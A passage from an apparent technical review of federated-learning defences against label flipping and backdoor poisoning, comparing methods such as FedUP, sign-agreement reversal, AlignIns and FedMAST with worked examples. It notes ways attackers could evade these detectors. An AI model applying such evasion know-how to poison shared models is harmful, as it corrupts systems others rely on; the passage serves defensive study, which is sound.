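Jebreel and colleagues designed their defence for label flipping. It uses their finding that benign and malicious gradients differ most at the output neurons of the source and target classes. The server doesn't know which classes the attackers chose, so it has to guess. In each round, it does the following:

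1. It computes each client's gradient for the output layer from the change in the client's weights.
2. It measures the length of the gradient at each output neuron, adds up the lengths over all clients, and picks the two neurons with the largest totals.
3. It divides the clients into two clusters according to their gradients at those two neurons. It uses k-means, which assigns each client to the nearer of two cluster centres.
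4. It rejects the cluster that is smaller or denser and averages the models of the remaining clients.

The server scores each cluster by its size and density. For each client in a cluster, it finds the largest angle between that client's gradient and any other in the cluster. It averages these angles, multiplies the result by the cluster's share of all clients, and rejects the cluster with the lower score. Suppose the average is 60° for 14 benign clients and 30° for 6 attackers. The scores are 0.7 × 60 = 42 and 0.3 × 30 = 9, so the server rejects the attackers. With ten clients in each cluster and the same average angles, the scores would be 30 and 15, and the server would still reject the attackers. Density helps because attackers who flip the same labels tend to send similar updates.

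The score can also lead the server to reject the wrong cluster. If 11 benign clients average 40° and nine attackers average 60°, the scores are 22 and 27 respectively, and the server rejects the benign majority. Attackers who know the rule could try to cause this by making their updates less alike.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, the defence excluded every attacker when data were IID, even when half of the clients flipped labels. With mildly non-IID data and 40% attackers, it also kept accuracy on the source class steady during training. The standard deviation of that accuracy was 0.15 times its mean, compared with 0.28 under plain averaging and 0.14 under averaging without attackers. The MNIST tests with IID data are less informative because nearly all the defences coped with up to 40% attackers, and plain averaging also did well.

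The CIFAR-10 attackers always relabelled dogs as cats. Networks often confuse the two even without an attack, which may have made the guess in step 2 easier. If the attackers had relabelled trucks as ships instead, the server might still have picked cats and dogs.

K-means always produces two clusters, so the server rejects some clients in every round, even if all of them are benign. This did little harm in the tests without attackers, where accuracy on the source class was about as stable as under plain averaging. False rejections would matter more if the server also removed the rejected clients' influence from the model, since that could damage a clean model when there are no attackers. Before doing so, the server would need further evidence, such as the same clients being rejected in many rounds.

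When each client holds only one class, the server uses HDBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance. The clusters then roughly correspond to classes. If two clusters have their largest gradient at the same neuron, the server rejects the smaller one. In the test with four attackers among the ten clients that held sevens, it did not flag any honest clients as attackers.

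To determine which version to use, the server can ask clients which classes they hold or infer this from the signs of their bias gradients, which tend to be negative for those classes.

The procedure returns a list of clients. It uses the two output neurons only as evidence about those clients and doesn't identify poisoned weights in earlier layers. Jebreel and colleagues left backdoor attacks for future work.

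### Scoring weights once the clients are known

Romandini and colleagues' algorithm, FedUP, starts from such a list of malicious clients. They mention LFighter, a later version of Jebreel and colleagues' defence, as one way to obtain it. (Nan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave the name *FedUP* to an unrelated method for deleting clients' data on request. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains an added filter, so it doesn't look for poisoned weights.)

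The server needs only the global model from the start of the last round and the models that clients returned. It averages the benign models and the malicious models separately. For each weight $j$, it then squares the difference between the averages and multiplies it by the global weight:

$$s_j = (\Delta_{M,j}-\Delta_{B,j})^2\, w_{t,j}.$$

The difference is the same whether the server averages updates or models. Within each layer, the server selects a fixed percentage of weights with the highest scores, and this selection is called the mask. The server takes the benign average as the new model and sets the weights in the mask to zero, but only in convolutional and fully connected layers. The remaining clients then train for a few recovery rounds.

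Romandini and colleagues multiply by the global weight because larger weights usually influence the network more. Multiplying by the weight also suits a method that sets weights to zero, because zeroing a weight of 0.05 hardly changes it, however much the groups disagree about it.

The paper's text describes selecting the weights with the highest magnitude, but the printed formula uses their signed values. The following four weights show the difference.

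| Weight | Global value | Group difference | Score as printed | Rank | Score with magnitude | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.03200 | 1 | 0.03200 | 1 (tie) |
| B | −0.8 | 0.20 | −0.03200 | 4 | 0.03200 | 1 (tie) |
| C | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.00800 | 2 | 0.00800 | 3 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.00048 | 3 | 0.00048 | 4 |

Weights A and B are equally large and equally contested, but the printed formula ranks A first and B last, below even D, on which the groups almost agree. A server that removed the two highest-ranked of the four weights would remove A and C using the printed formula, but A and B using magnitudes.

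The printed formula never selects a negative weight while any contested positive weight remains. If half of a layer's weights are positive, a 10% mask will contain only positive ones. Many layers receive their features from ReLU, which never outputs negative values, so removing only positive weights from such a layer can only lower its neurons' inputs. Romandini and colleagues may have used magnitudes in their experiments, as their text suggests. Implementations of the method should use the weight's absolute value.

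Even with this correction, a high score isn't a direct measure of poisoning. In the one-weight example with equal curvature, the gap between the groups is always 0.2. With six attackers among 20 clients, the weight settles at 0.4 and scores 0.2² × 0.4 = 0.016. With nine attackers, it settles at 0.1 and scores 0.004, although the attackers have shifted it further. The undefended weight at −0.95 still scores about 400 times lower than the one at 0.4, even after multiplying by the global weight.

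The mask also has a fixed size, however many weights the attackers have poisoned, so a clean model would lose as many weights as a poisoned one. In ResNet18, a 10% mask selects about 1.1 million weights. It selects 512 in the output layer, so it can cover at most half of the 1,024 weights that feed the two neurons affected by label flipping. It also selects 10% of the weights in early layers, where the groups may agree on nearly everything.

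The ranking can tolerate some mistakes in the list of clients. Suppose all benign clients send the same update and all attackers send another. If some clients have the wrong label, the measured gap on each weight is the true gap multiplied by

$$q_M - q_B,$$

where $q_M$ is the share of real attackers in the group labelled malicious, and $q_B$ their share in the group labelled benign. If a detector misses two of the six attackers, this factor is 1 − 2/16 = 0.875. If it finds all six but also accuses two benign clients, the factor is 6/8 − 0 = 0.75. Every gap shrinks by the same factor, so the order of the weights stays the same. In practice, clients within a group differ, and these differences can hide the smaller gaps. Any attackers the detector misses also remain in the benign average and take part in the recovery rounds.

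### How many weights to remove

Romandini and colleagues start with three considerations for choosing the percentage of weights to remove. A server can remove more if benign and malicious updates are easy to tell apart and if the model recovers quickly. It has to remove more if the model is slow to forget malicious training by itself. They argue that all three favour higher percentages when clients' data are similar, so they estimate the percentage from the average cosine similarity of clients' last layers:

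$$z = \frac{\text{similarity} - 0.5}{0.5}, \qquad P = 0.01 + 0.14\,z^5.$$

$P$ rises from 1% at a similarity of 0.5 to 15% at a similarity of 1. The fifth power keeps $P$ low until the similarity is high. The paper's stated percentages match the formula in only one of two cases.

| Data | Similarity | $z$ | $P$ from the formula | $P$ stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-IID | 0.89 | 0.78 | 5.0% | about 5% |
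| IID | 0.99 | 0.98 | 13.7% | about 10% |

Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since a similarity of 0.985 would still give 13.0%. To get 10%, the similarity would have to be about 0.958.

The poisoning experiments used the best removal percentage for each setting, which was 10–12% for IID data and 3–6% for non-IID data. The formula would therefore remove more than the best share for IID data. Small deviations made little difference to the final result, so this may add only a few recovery rounds. However, a comparison without attackers used 30%, twice the formula's maximum. A real server couldn't find the best percentage this way, because judging the result requires the attackers' data.

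The similarity also depends on how far training moves the weights. All clients start a round from the same weights, so their trained layers resemble one another whatever their data. Suppose each client's last layer moves by 35% of its original length, at right angles to the original weights and to the other clients' movements. The similarity between two clients is then 1/(1 + 0.35²) = 0.89, and the formula gives 5%. If a learning rate ten times lower reduced the movement to 3.5%, the similarity would be 0.999 and the formula would give 14.8% with the same data. The constants in the formula may therefore need adjusting for each training schedule.

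### Reversing steps on which clients disagree

Ozdayi and colleagues' older method needs no list of malicious clients. For each weight, the server counts +1 for every client that raises it and −1 for every client that lowers it. If the total is far enough from zero in either direction, the server applies the average update, $\bar\Delta$, as usual. Otherwise, it applies the same step in the opposite direction:

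$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \begin{cases} +\bar\Delta & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_t^k)\right| \ge \theta,\\[2pt] -\bar\Delta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold θ sets how much agreement the server requires. The table uses ten clients and θ = 4. Each client changes the weight by 0.01, except for one attacker in the last row, who lowers it by 0.20.

| Clients raising / lowering the weight | Sum of signs | Average update | Server's step |
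|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 1 | 8 | +0.008 | +0.008 |
| 7 / 3 | 4 | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| 6 / 4 | 2 | +0.002 | −0.002 |
| 5 / 5, including the attacker | 0 | −0.019 | +0.019 |

In the last row, the nine benign clients are nearly evenly split, as they would be on an undefended weight. Under plain averaging, the attacker alone would determine the direction. Under the new rule, the attacker's large update moves the weight away from the attacker's goal.

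Unlike ordinary sign voting, the rule can therefore protect undefended weights. Suppose nine benign clients vote at random and one attacker always votes to lower the weight. With θ = 4, the server reverses the step in 66% of rounds. If the attacker's update is large enough to dominate the average, the weight drifts away from the attacker's target.

The third row shows the rule's drawback, since four of ten benign clients could disagree just because of noise. Near the benign optimum, votes are almost random, so the server reverses most steps and pushes the weight away until the gradient is large enough for benign clients to agree on a direction. This may be why Ozdayi and colleagues found that training converged more slowly with their rule.

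Their convergence proof assumes that the vote on a weight misses the threshold less than 25% of the time. For ten benign clients and θ = 4, it misses 12% of the time if each client has an 80% chance of voting for the correct direction, but 56% if that chance is 60%. The assumption is therefore likely to fail late in training, when gradients are small compared with the noise.

### Choosing the threshold

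Ozdayi and colleagues suggest a value of θ from one more than the number of attackers up to the number of benign clients. The lower limit ensures that attackers can't reach the threshold by themselves. The upper limit is too high if attackers vote against the benign clients. In the federation of twenty, if all 14 benign clients agree and all 6 attackers oppose them, the total is 14 − 6 = 8, so the server needs a threshold of 7 or 8.

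With nine attackers, no threshold meets both conditions. The threshold would have to be at least 10, but the votes total only 11 − 9 = 2 even if all benign clients agree. A threshold of 10 would therefore make the server reverse steps that the entire benign majority supports. When all attackers vote one way on a weight and all benign clients vote the other, a threshold can meet both conditions only if attackers make up less than a third of the clients.

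### Results with and without the sign-agreement rule

In the main IID test, which used Fashion-MNIST, corrupt clients added a small plus sign to pictures of sandals and labelled them as sneakers. The new rule blocked the backdoor completely, whereas averaging, the median and sign voting all let it through every time. For the non-IID test, Ozdayi and colleagues used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 1% of them taking part in each round. The corrupt clients tried to make the model classify ones with a plus sign as sevens.

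| Data | Corrupt clients | Backdoor, averaging | Backdoor, new rule | Accuracy, averaging | Accuracy, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 10% | 100% | 0% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 40% | 99.8% | 0% | 92.7% | 82.5% |
| Digits, non-IID | 10% | 99.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 95.2% |
| Digits, non-IID | 20% | 99.5% | 4.3% | 97.9% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 10% | 88.6% | 9.0% | 79.4% | 77.5% |

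The remaining 9% on CIFAR-10 isn't far above the 6.6% in a model that was never attacked. The rule lowers accuracy, especially with non-IID data or many attackers. In the test with 40% corrupt clients, 16 of the 40 clients were attackers and the threshold was 20. Even if all 24 benign clients had voted the same way on a weight, 16 opposing votes from the attackers would have reduced the total to 8, so the server would have reversed the step. Ozdayi and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for these tests may have been higher than necessary.

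They repeated the IID test with three other triggers and various levels of update clipping and added noise. With the rule on, the backdoor's success rate stayed below 10% in all but one case. With a copyright-logo trigger and no clipping or noise, it was 98.7%. The same trigger with a tiny amount of noise had a rate of 0%, so the 98.7% may be a misprint or the result of a failed run.

Because the rule slows training, the researchers also tried turning it on only when the model had nearly converged. In the IID test, they did this in round 41, when the backdoor worked every time. By round 124 the backdoor no longer worked, and overall accuracy was 93.1%. The server had removed the backdoor without identifying the corrupt clients, which were still participating.

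Reversal can work even though attackers have little reason to change a finished backdoor. Their updates are small but still have a direction, and if benign clients' votes are split, the server moves the weights in the opposite direction. As the backdoor weakens, the attackers send larger updates, which makes the reversed steps larger too.

Results were less stable in the non-IID test. With a threshold of 7, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 2% but rose again to 45% by round 500. With a threshold of 8, the success rate ended at 1.4%, although overall accuracy dropped to 93.4%.

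Such a small change may have mattered partly because the total of 33 up-or-down votes is always odd, so a threshold of 8 requires a total of at least 9. Suppose three attackers always vote down and 30 benign clients vote at random. The total reaches a threshold of 7 in the attackers' direction in 29% of rounds, but a threshold of 8 in 18%.

To check their explanation, Ozdayi and colleagues picked two sets of weights in each round: the 100 with the most influence on the attackers' answer for triggered images, and the 100 with the most influence on the correct answer. They then compared how the server's steps affected the two sets. Benign clients had more influence than attackers over how the model handled the trigger when the rule was on, but attackers soon had more when it was off. This method finds poisoned weights more directly, but it requires images with the trigger, which a server normally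 doesn't have.

The rule identifies weights on which clients disagree in a particular round. Those weights aren't necessarily poisoned, because noise or ordinary differences in benign data can also cause disagreement.

### When the server cannot see individual updates

As published, all three procedures need individual updates, so they don't work with secure aggregation. Some could work with less information. FedUP's score, for example, uses only two group averages, so a server could run secure aggregation once for benign clients and once for malicious ones. But the server would still have to sort clients into those groups, and clustering methods such as Jebreel and colleagues' need individual updates to do that.

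Ozdayi and colleagues' rule needs no groups. The server could securely add up the clients' updates and, separately, their signs. But a malicious client could then submit signs that don't match its update, and the server would have no direct way to notice.

Even the sum of signs reveals something about individual clients. If ten clients' signs add up to 10, the server knows that every client voted +1. *TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) therefore presents a protocol for sign voting that reveals only which side won. Devices send votes to nearby edge servers, which report to a central cloud server. Each device splits its vote into random-looking shares and distributes them among the other devices. Together, the devices can compute the majority without revealing the total.

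The majority depends only on the total, so they can write it as a polynomial and evaluate it on the hidden number. Whether the total reaches a threshold also depends only on that number, so the same technique could in principle support a version of Ozdayi and colleagues' test.

The protocol tolerates missing and corrupted shares, but it can't detect a malicious vote that a client submits correctly. An attacker who trains on flipped labels follows every cryptographic step but votes for the wrong direction. The protocol also assumes that the cloud server doesn't collude with the edge servers.

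Other systems add checks to secure aggregation. Joo and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove a fact about its update without revealing the update. A server could use them to limit the length of updates, for example. That would stop attackers from sending greatly enlarged updates, but label-flipping attackers usually send updates of ordinary length. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) instead combines existing robust rules with private coded computing, which distributes encoded data among several machines.

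*Giskard* (2026) also addresses this problem, for large decentralised federations, as does *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), for clients with different kinds of data. *DSFL* (2025) uses two servers and secure aggregation within groups of clients.

Grouping is a natural compromise, because a server that sees one sum per group can still compare groups. But random grouping can put attackers in most of the groups. If a server randomly divides the federation of twenty into five groups of four, each group has a 21% chance of containing no attackers, so on average only about one group would be entirely benign. The other groups' sums would mix benign and malicious updates. Smaller groups would make the comparison clearer but reveal more about each client.

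## When benign clients disagree with each other

A large gap on a weight shows that two groups of clients have data favouring different values for it. Romandini and colleagues treat such a gap as evidence of poisoning, but benign clients can produce one too. Their method removes fewer weights when clients' data differ, which limits the damage from a false alarm but can't prevent one.

### Two federations with the same updates

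Suppose 20 honest hospitals train a model to diagnose patients from chest scans. Six are specialist centres that correctly identify a rare lung disease. The other 14 see similar patients but record the disease as ordinary pneumonia, because they don't run the laboratory test that tells the two apart.

Suppose another federation holds the same scans, but these patients actually have pneumonia. Fourteen benign hospitals label the scans correctly, while six attackers relabel them as the rare disease but otherwise follow the protocol.

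Each client has the same images, labels and starting weights in both federations. If the clients also draw the same random batches, each one sends the same update in both federations in every round. A server would therefore compute the same cosine similarities, clusters, vote counts and weight rankings in both.

A server that receives only updates must therefore treat the two federations alike. If it removes the minority's influence in 95% of such attacks, it also removes the specialists' knowledge in 95% of the honest cases. The updates don't change the probability of an attack either, so an initial estimate of 10% should stay at 10%. Assuming an honest majority doesn't help, because most of the honest hospitals can be wrong.

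Outside information could settle the matter, and in this example a reliable laboratory result for one disputed patient would be enough. An ordinary test set might not be enough, because it may contain no such patients or may label them as the majority does. The server could also find out which hospitals run the laboratory test. Records from before a suspected attack are weaker evidence, because a hospital's updates also change when it buys a new scanner or adopts a new test.

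Besides flipping labels, many real attackers add triggers, enlarge their updates or coordinate with each other, and detectors look for the traces these tactics leave. Each detector therefore depends on an assumption about how attackers differ from unusual benign clients.

### How disagreement lowers the tolerable share

Disagreement among benign clients causes trouble even if the server only has to compute a good average, not identify the attackers. Suppose 14 clients send 0 and six send 1. If the six are malicious, the benign clients all sent 0 and the correct average is 0. But the six may be benign, and six of the clients that sent 0 may be malicious. The benign average is then 6/14, or about 0.43. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so if it outputs 0 in the first, it also outputs 0 in the second, where it is off by 0.43.

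*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) proves that when a share α of clients is malicious, no algorithm can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α) times the largest distance between two benign clients' preferred models. The bound holds even if attackers only falsify their data.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that disagreement can also lower the malicious share that an algorithm can tolerate, which is below one half at best. Let $L_i$ be the loss of benign client $i$, and $\bar L$ the average benign loss. They assume that, for any weights, the benign clients' gradients satisfy

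$$\operatorname*{mean}_i \|\nabla L_i - \nabla \bar L\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla \bar L\|^2.$$

The left side measures how much benign gradients differ. $G$ limits the disagreement that remains at the best weights, where the average gradient is zero. $B$ limits how fast disagreement grows as the average gradient grows. (It is a number here, unrelated to the subscript for benign clients.) If the server knows no more than this, and $G$ is above zero, an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error only if

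$$\alpha < \frac{1}{2+B^2}, \qquad\text{and then}\qquad \text{error} \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{\alpha\,G^2}{1-(2+B^2)\,\alpha}.$$

The error is how far the average benign loss is above its minimum, and μ is a lower bound on the loss's curvature. When 30% of clients are attackers, the minimum error is four times as large with $B = 1$ as with $B = 0$.

In an example from Allouah and colleagues' paper, $B = 1$. One client's gradient equals the weight θ, and the other's is always zero because its data don't involve θ. The average gradient is θ/2, and each client's gradient differs from it by θ/2, so the mean squared difference equals the square of the average gradient. The limit on the malicious share is then 1/3, so at most six of 20 clients can be malicious.

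The example extends to any number of clients. If a fraction $s$ of benign clients have data that affect the weight, all to the same degree, then $B^2 = (1-s)/s$.

| Benign clients whose data affect the weight | $B^2$ | Malicious share must be below |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 50% |
| Half | 1 | 33% |
| 6 of 14 | 1.33 | 30% |
| One in ten | 9 | 9% |

Putting this value of $B^2$ into the limit gives $\alpha < s(1-\alpha)$, so there must be fewer attackers than benign clients whose data affect the weight. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) had described a similar condition in words: to succeed, attackers must have more influence on their target class than all honest clients together.

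Allouah and colleagues' proof uses another pair of indistinguishable federations. In a federation of 20, six clients would push the model toward one value, six would push it toward another, and eight would barely push it toward either. Either group of six could be malicious. The eight are honest in both cases, but their losses are too flat to show which group is malicious.

These are worst-case limits, so a particular federation may tolerate a larger share of attackers. Allouah and colleagues trained a logistic regression on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit, while the attackers reversed the signs of their gradients. All four aggregation rules they tested, including the median, worked with three attackers but failed with four, when the malicious share passed one quarter. If each client's data affected only its own digit, the limit from the table would be 9%. But every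 image also changes the scores of the other digits, which may be why the rules tolerated more attackers.

### One class per client

Jebreel and colleagues' test shows how this extreme affects detection. Each client held only one digit, and four of the ten clients with sevens relabelled them as ones. The clients' gradients formed a separate cluster for each digit, and the four attackers formed a small cluster right beside the benign clients that held ones.

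The attackers ended up there because the direction of an output-layer update depends mainly on the labels. They lower the score for seven more than clients that really have ones do, because the network partly recognises the attackers' images as sevens. But all the clients without sevens lower that score too, so the difference is hard to see.

Rejecting the smaller of two clusters for the same digit worked here because ten benign clients held ones and only four attackers imitated them. But if some benign clients write a one as a plain stroke and others add a flag and a base, they might form two clusters, and the server would reject the clients with the rarer style. The server also rejects clients outside any cluster, which lets it catch a single attacker but could also exclude a single hospital with unusual patients.

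Even without attackers, median aggregation handled this split badly. During training, the standard deviation of accuracy on sevens was 2.5 times the mean, compared with 0.27 times under plain averaging. Only a tenth of the clients have examples of any given digit, so the median mostly reflects clients that have none.

Defences that treat similar updates as suspicious can fail too. Fung and colleagues' FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, since attackers with a common goal tend to send similar updates. When Jebreel and colleagues tested it on IID MNIST data, the attack succeeded almost every time. The benign clients' updates were also similar, so FoolsGold penalised them.

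### Weights that matter to only some clients

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Disparities Dissection for Backdoor Defense in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, tried to separate backdoors from ordinary differences by measuring which weights matter to each client. After training, a client computes the importance of weight $j$ as

$$F_j = \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)}\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial w_j}\right)^2,$$

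where the mean is over its own examples. This approximates one diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, and it is large when the client's predictions are sensitive to the weight. The client rescales its values to run from 0 to 1 and sends them to the server with its model.

The server multiplies each weight's update by its importance and measures how far each client's result is from the average of all clients. It clusters the clients by this distance and rejects the cluster farther from the average. It then enlarges the remaining updates by up to 46%, depending on importance, and averages them.

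A weight that responds only to a trigger is important to an attacker but not to benign clients, so the method can highlight undefended weights. This signal, like the gap between updates, may fade once the backdoor works.

Huang and colleagues used ten clients, two or three of them malicious. They drew the non-IID data from Dirichlet distributions with parameters of 0.5 and 0.3, where a lower value makes the clients' mixes of classes more uneven. With 30% malicious clients and a parameter of 0.5, the backdoor failed on 91% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 41% under plain averaging. Accuracy rose slightly, from 64.1% to 65.6%. The importance values contributed much of the improvement against the backdoor. In a version without the final enlargement, the backdoor failed on 90% of triggered images with the importance values but only 29% without them. The defense was weaker on USPS,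 a set of handwritten digits, where the backdoor failed on 78% of triggered images at a parameter of 0.3.

The server has to trust importance values it can't check, and an attacker can send false ones. Huang and colleagues themselves criticise defences that run on clients because attackers can ignore them. They also acknowledge that their method doesn't remove a backdoor already in the model.

The specialist hospitals would have the same problem as before, because the weights that help identify the rare disease matter mainly to them. The rejection rule also favours whichever group is larger. If the two groups' weighted updates differ by 1 and six of the 20 clients are attackers, benign clients are 0.3 from the average and attackers are 0.7 from it. With 12 attackers, the distances are 0.6 and 0.4, so the server would reject the benign clients.

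### The signs of the largest changes

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) introduces AlignIns, a method that avoids relying on information from clients. For each weight, AlignIns finds the sign that most clients' updates share. It then takes the 30% of weights that changed most in each client's update and counts how many moved in the majority's direction. It also measures the cosine similarity between each client's update and the current global model.

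The server rejects a client if either score is more than one standard deviation from the median of all clients. Unusually high agreement counts against a client too, so an attacker can't pass by copying the majority's signs exactly. The server then shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median length of the remaining updates.

The main tests had 20 clients, four of which were malicious and poisoned half of their data. Xu and colleagues measured each part's contribution on CIFAR-10, using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 for the non-IID data. The table shows how often the backdoor worked.

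| Parts in use | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Cosine similarity only | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Both checks | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Both checks and the limit on length | 2.4% | 1.7% |

Either check is enough to stop the backdoor when benign clients have similar data. When their data differ, the backdoor still works on nearly half of the triggered images even with both checks, and the method succeeds only when the server also limits the length of updates. Comparing directions alone evidently didn't separate malicious from benign disagreement.

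The thresholds are also strict. If the scores were normally distributed and independent, each check would reject 32% of clients, and the two together 53%, even without an attack. In Xu and colleagues' non-IID tests without attackers, the checks lowered accuracy modestly, from 85.1% to 83.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.3% to 59.2% on CIFAR-100. Ozdayi and colleagues' rule, which reverses steps on which clients disagree, reached only 59.9% on the same CIFAR-10 data. It blocked the backdoors but also undid much of what the benign clients had learned.

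AlignIns has a proven guarantee only when fewer than a third of the clients are malicious, and Xu and colleagues tested it with up to 30%. Their one test on text used Sentiment140, a set of tweets that the model sorts into positive and negative, and the attackers' trigger was an added sentence. The defence did about as well as possible. The model gave the attackers' answer for 41.4% of triggered tweets, compared with 41.6% when the server knew exactly which clients to exclude.

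Sorting tweets is a much simpler task than writing, so this result may not hold when clients fine-tune a language model to write. A language model learns to predict the next word, and honest people continue the same sentence in different ways. Benign clients could therefore disagree at almost every word, even if none of them has a wrong label.

### Clients from different domains

Clients can hold the same classes in equal proportions and still disagree because their images look different. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DoBlock*, tested this and its effect on AlignIns with digits from four sources: two sets of handwriting, one of computer-generated images, and one of photographed house numbers.

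| Source of digits | Accuracy, averaging | Accuracy, AlignIns | Backdoor success, AlignIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwriting) | 97.8% | 90.5% | 24.1% |
| USPS (handwriting) | 96.5% | 84.4% | 43.4% |
| Computer-generated | 44.6% | 22.4% | 84.9% |
| House numbers | 89.1% | 34.8% | 96.7% |

Accuracy fell by 54 points on house numbers and 7 on MNIST. The difference would make sense if the filter mostly kept clients with handwritten digits and rejected benign clients whose images looked different. Many of the attackers' updates must also have passed, since the backdoor still worked on 62% of triggered images on average.

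DoBlock limits backdoors without trying to identify malicious clients. Each client keeps its classifier local and shares only a small module that adjusts an image's style, such as its brightness and texture. The client first trains this module while holding its classifier fixed, then trains the classifier on its own data. The server averages the style modules. A benign client's classifier never trains on triggered images with false labels, so it has little chance to learn the backdoor. On the same digits, DoBlock cut the backdoor's average success rate on triggered images from 99.4% under plain averaging to 0.7%, and raised accuracy from 82.0% to 90.2%.

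Part of the gain in accuracy probably comes from giving each client its own classifier instead of training one for all four sources. But clients then no longer share what they learn about which examples belong to which class. A hospital with no confirmed cases of the rare disease couldn't learn to diagnose it from the specialists, though that may be why it joined the federation. The design keeps false labels out of benign clients' classifiers even if most clients are malicious, but a malicious majority would still control the shared style module.

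### Making benign clients more alike

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, try to reduce benign disagreement before the server looks for attackers. In their method, FedDAB, each client adds a term to its loss that pulls the features its network computes for an image towards those of the global model and away from those of its own previous model, in both direction and size.

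The server then checks each client's average cosine similarity to the others and the signs of its largest changes. Unlike in AlignIns, the server also includes signs from the previous three rounds, so one unusual round matters less. The other steps, including the limit on update length, are similar.

The tests used 20 clients and mildly non-IID data, with a Dirichlet parameter of 1. The table gives the success rate of a simple fixed-trigger backdoor on Fashion-MNIST.

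| Malicious share | Averaging | AlignIns | FedDAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92.4% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 95.3% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 98.3% | 8.4% | 4.2% |

FedDAB's advantage appears only with more attackers. Its result with 50% malicious clients is surprising, because the server treats clients near the median as benign. The proven guarantee again stops at one third. FedDAB probably worked because this attack still left recognisable traces. The success rates come from the round with the highest accuracy on clean images, and that round may not be typical of the whole run.

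If attackers only flip labels and otherwise train as instructed, the added loss term moves their updates closer to everyone else's too. It also discourages the specialist hospitals from learning features that the global model lacks.

### Using each client's history

Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, assume that an attacker who hides one trace will leave another. Their detector, FedMAST, measures 22 features of each update, such as its length, its direction and how much of the change is in the last layer. It applies three tests:

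- whether related features are far from the median of the round
- whether a pair of features is unusual in combination
- whether the update differs from those the server accepted in the past

The server normally rejects an update that fails at least two of these. It also tracks how each client's updates change over time. For several layers, it computes the update's singular values, which show whether the update is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. An attacker's updates may look ordinary in each round but keep shifting this pattern the same way. The server therefore adds up the shifts for each client and can reject a client on this evidence alone.

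Subramanian and colleagues trained a small network of about 270,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. They selected ten clients per round, of which one to four were malicious. Across six attacks, backdoor success averaged 0.9–2.6% over the last 100 rounds. One attack made each layer's update point in a benign direction. Against it, AlignIns rejected 65% of benign updates but only 46% of malicious ones, while FedMAST rejected 24% of benign updates and 92% of malicious ones. Without its record of gradual shifts, FedMAST let this backdoor work on 24% of triggered images instead of 1%.

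The false alarms were concentrated in a few clients. Over the six experiments, five benign clients accounted for a third of all wrongful rejections, although they made up only 6.5% of benign appearances. The server rejected their updates 69% of the time, compared with 13.5% for benign clients overall. In a run with more uneven data, another group of five had a rejection rate of 83%. Their mixes of classes were much like everyone else's, so unusual class proportions don't explain the rejections.

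These clients are in much the same position as the specialist hospitals. Overall accuracy in that run fell only from 95.7% to 95.3%, but a loss that affects mainly five clients in a hundred can go unnoticed on a central test set. Subramanian and colleagues suggest calibrating the detector for each client.

In the main tests, the server also had outside information, because it started with records from 50 attack-free rounds. In a test without these records, the server accepted malicious updates in the first two rounds, and the backdoor worked about 20% of the time. The server then rejected all 98 remaining malicious updates. FedMAST also needs stable client identities, since an attacker who returns under a new name starts with a clean record.

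When attackers made up half of the clients in each round, the backdoor's average success rate rose to 8%, and it reached 14% in the last round. If they made up more than half, the medians would reflect the attackers instead of the benign clients. Comparing clients with past updates could still help in principle, but the server skips this check when the median client is too far from those updates. A malicious majority could therefore disable the check by submitting updates far from past ones.

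Attackers can outnumber benign clients in a round without being a majority of the federation. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, this will happen in about 4% of rounds, or roughly eight times in 200 rounds.

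## Does removing the most divergent weights remove the poison

Even when the server knows exactly which clients are malicious, the weights on which they differ most from benign clients may not be the ones that carry the attack. If the server has found the right weights, setting them to zero should erase the attack and spare most of what the model has learned from benign clients. Romandini and colleagues tested this with FedUP, which ranks weights by their size and by how much the two groups differ on them.

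### Thirty poisoned federations

The tests used federations of 5, 10 and 20 clients, with the malicious share ranging from 30% to just under half (such as 9 clients out of 20). In the label-flipping tests, clients trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST. In the backdoor tests, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each test had an IID and a non-IID version, for 30 settings in all. The table gives results before the repair and after the recovery rounds.

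| Attack and data | Malicious clients | Attackers' answer, before and after | Attackers' answer, retrained model | Test accuracy, before and after | Recovery rounds | Retraining rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, CIFAR-10, IID | 6 of 20 | 60% → 5% | 4% | 80% → 78% | 2 | 42 |
| Label flipping, CIFAR-10, non-IID | 6 of 20 | 37% → 11% | 11% | 79% → 77% | 4 | 75 |
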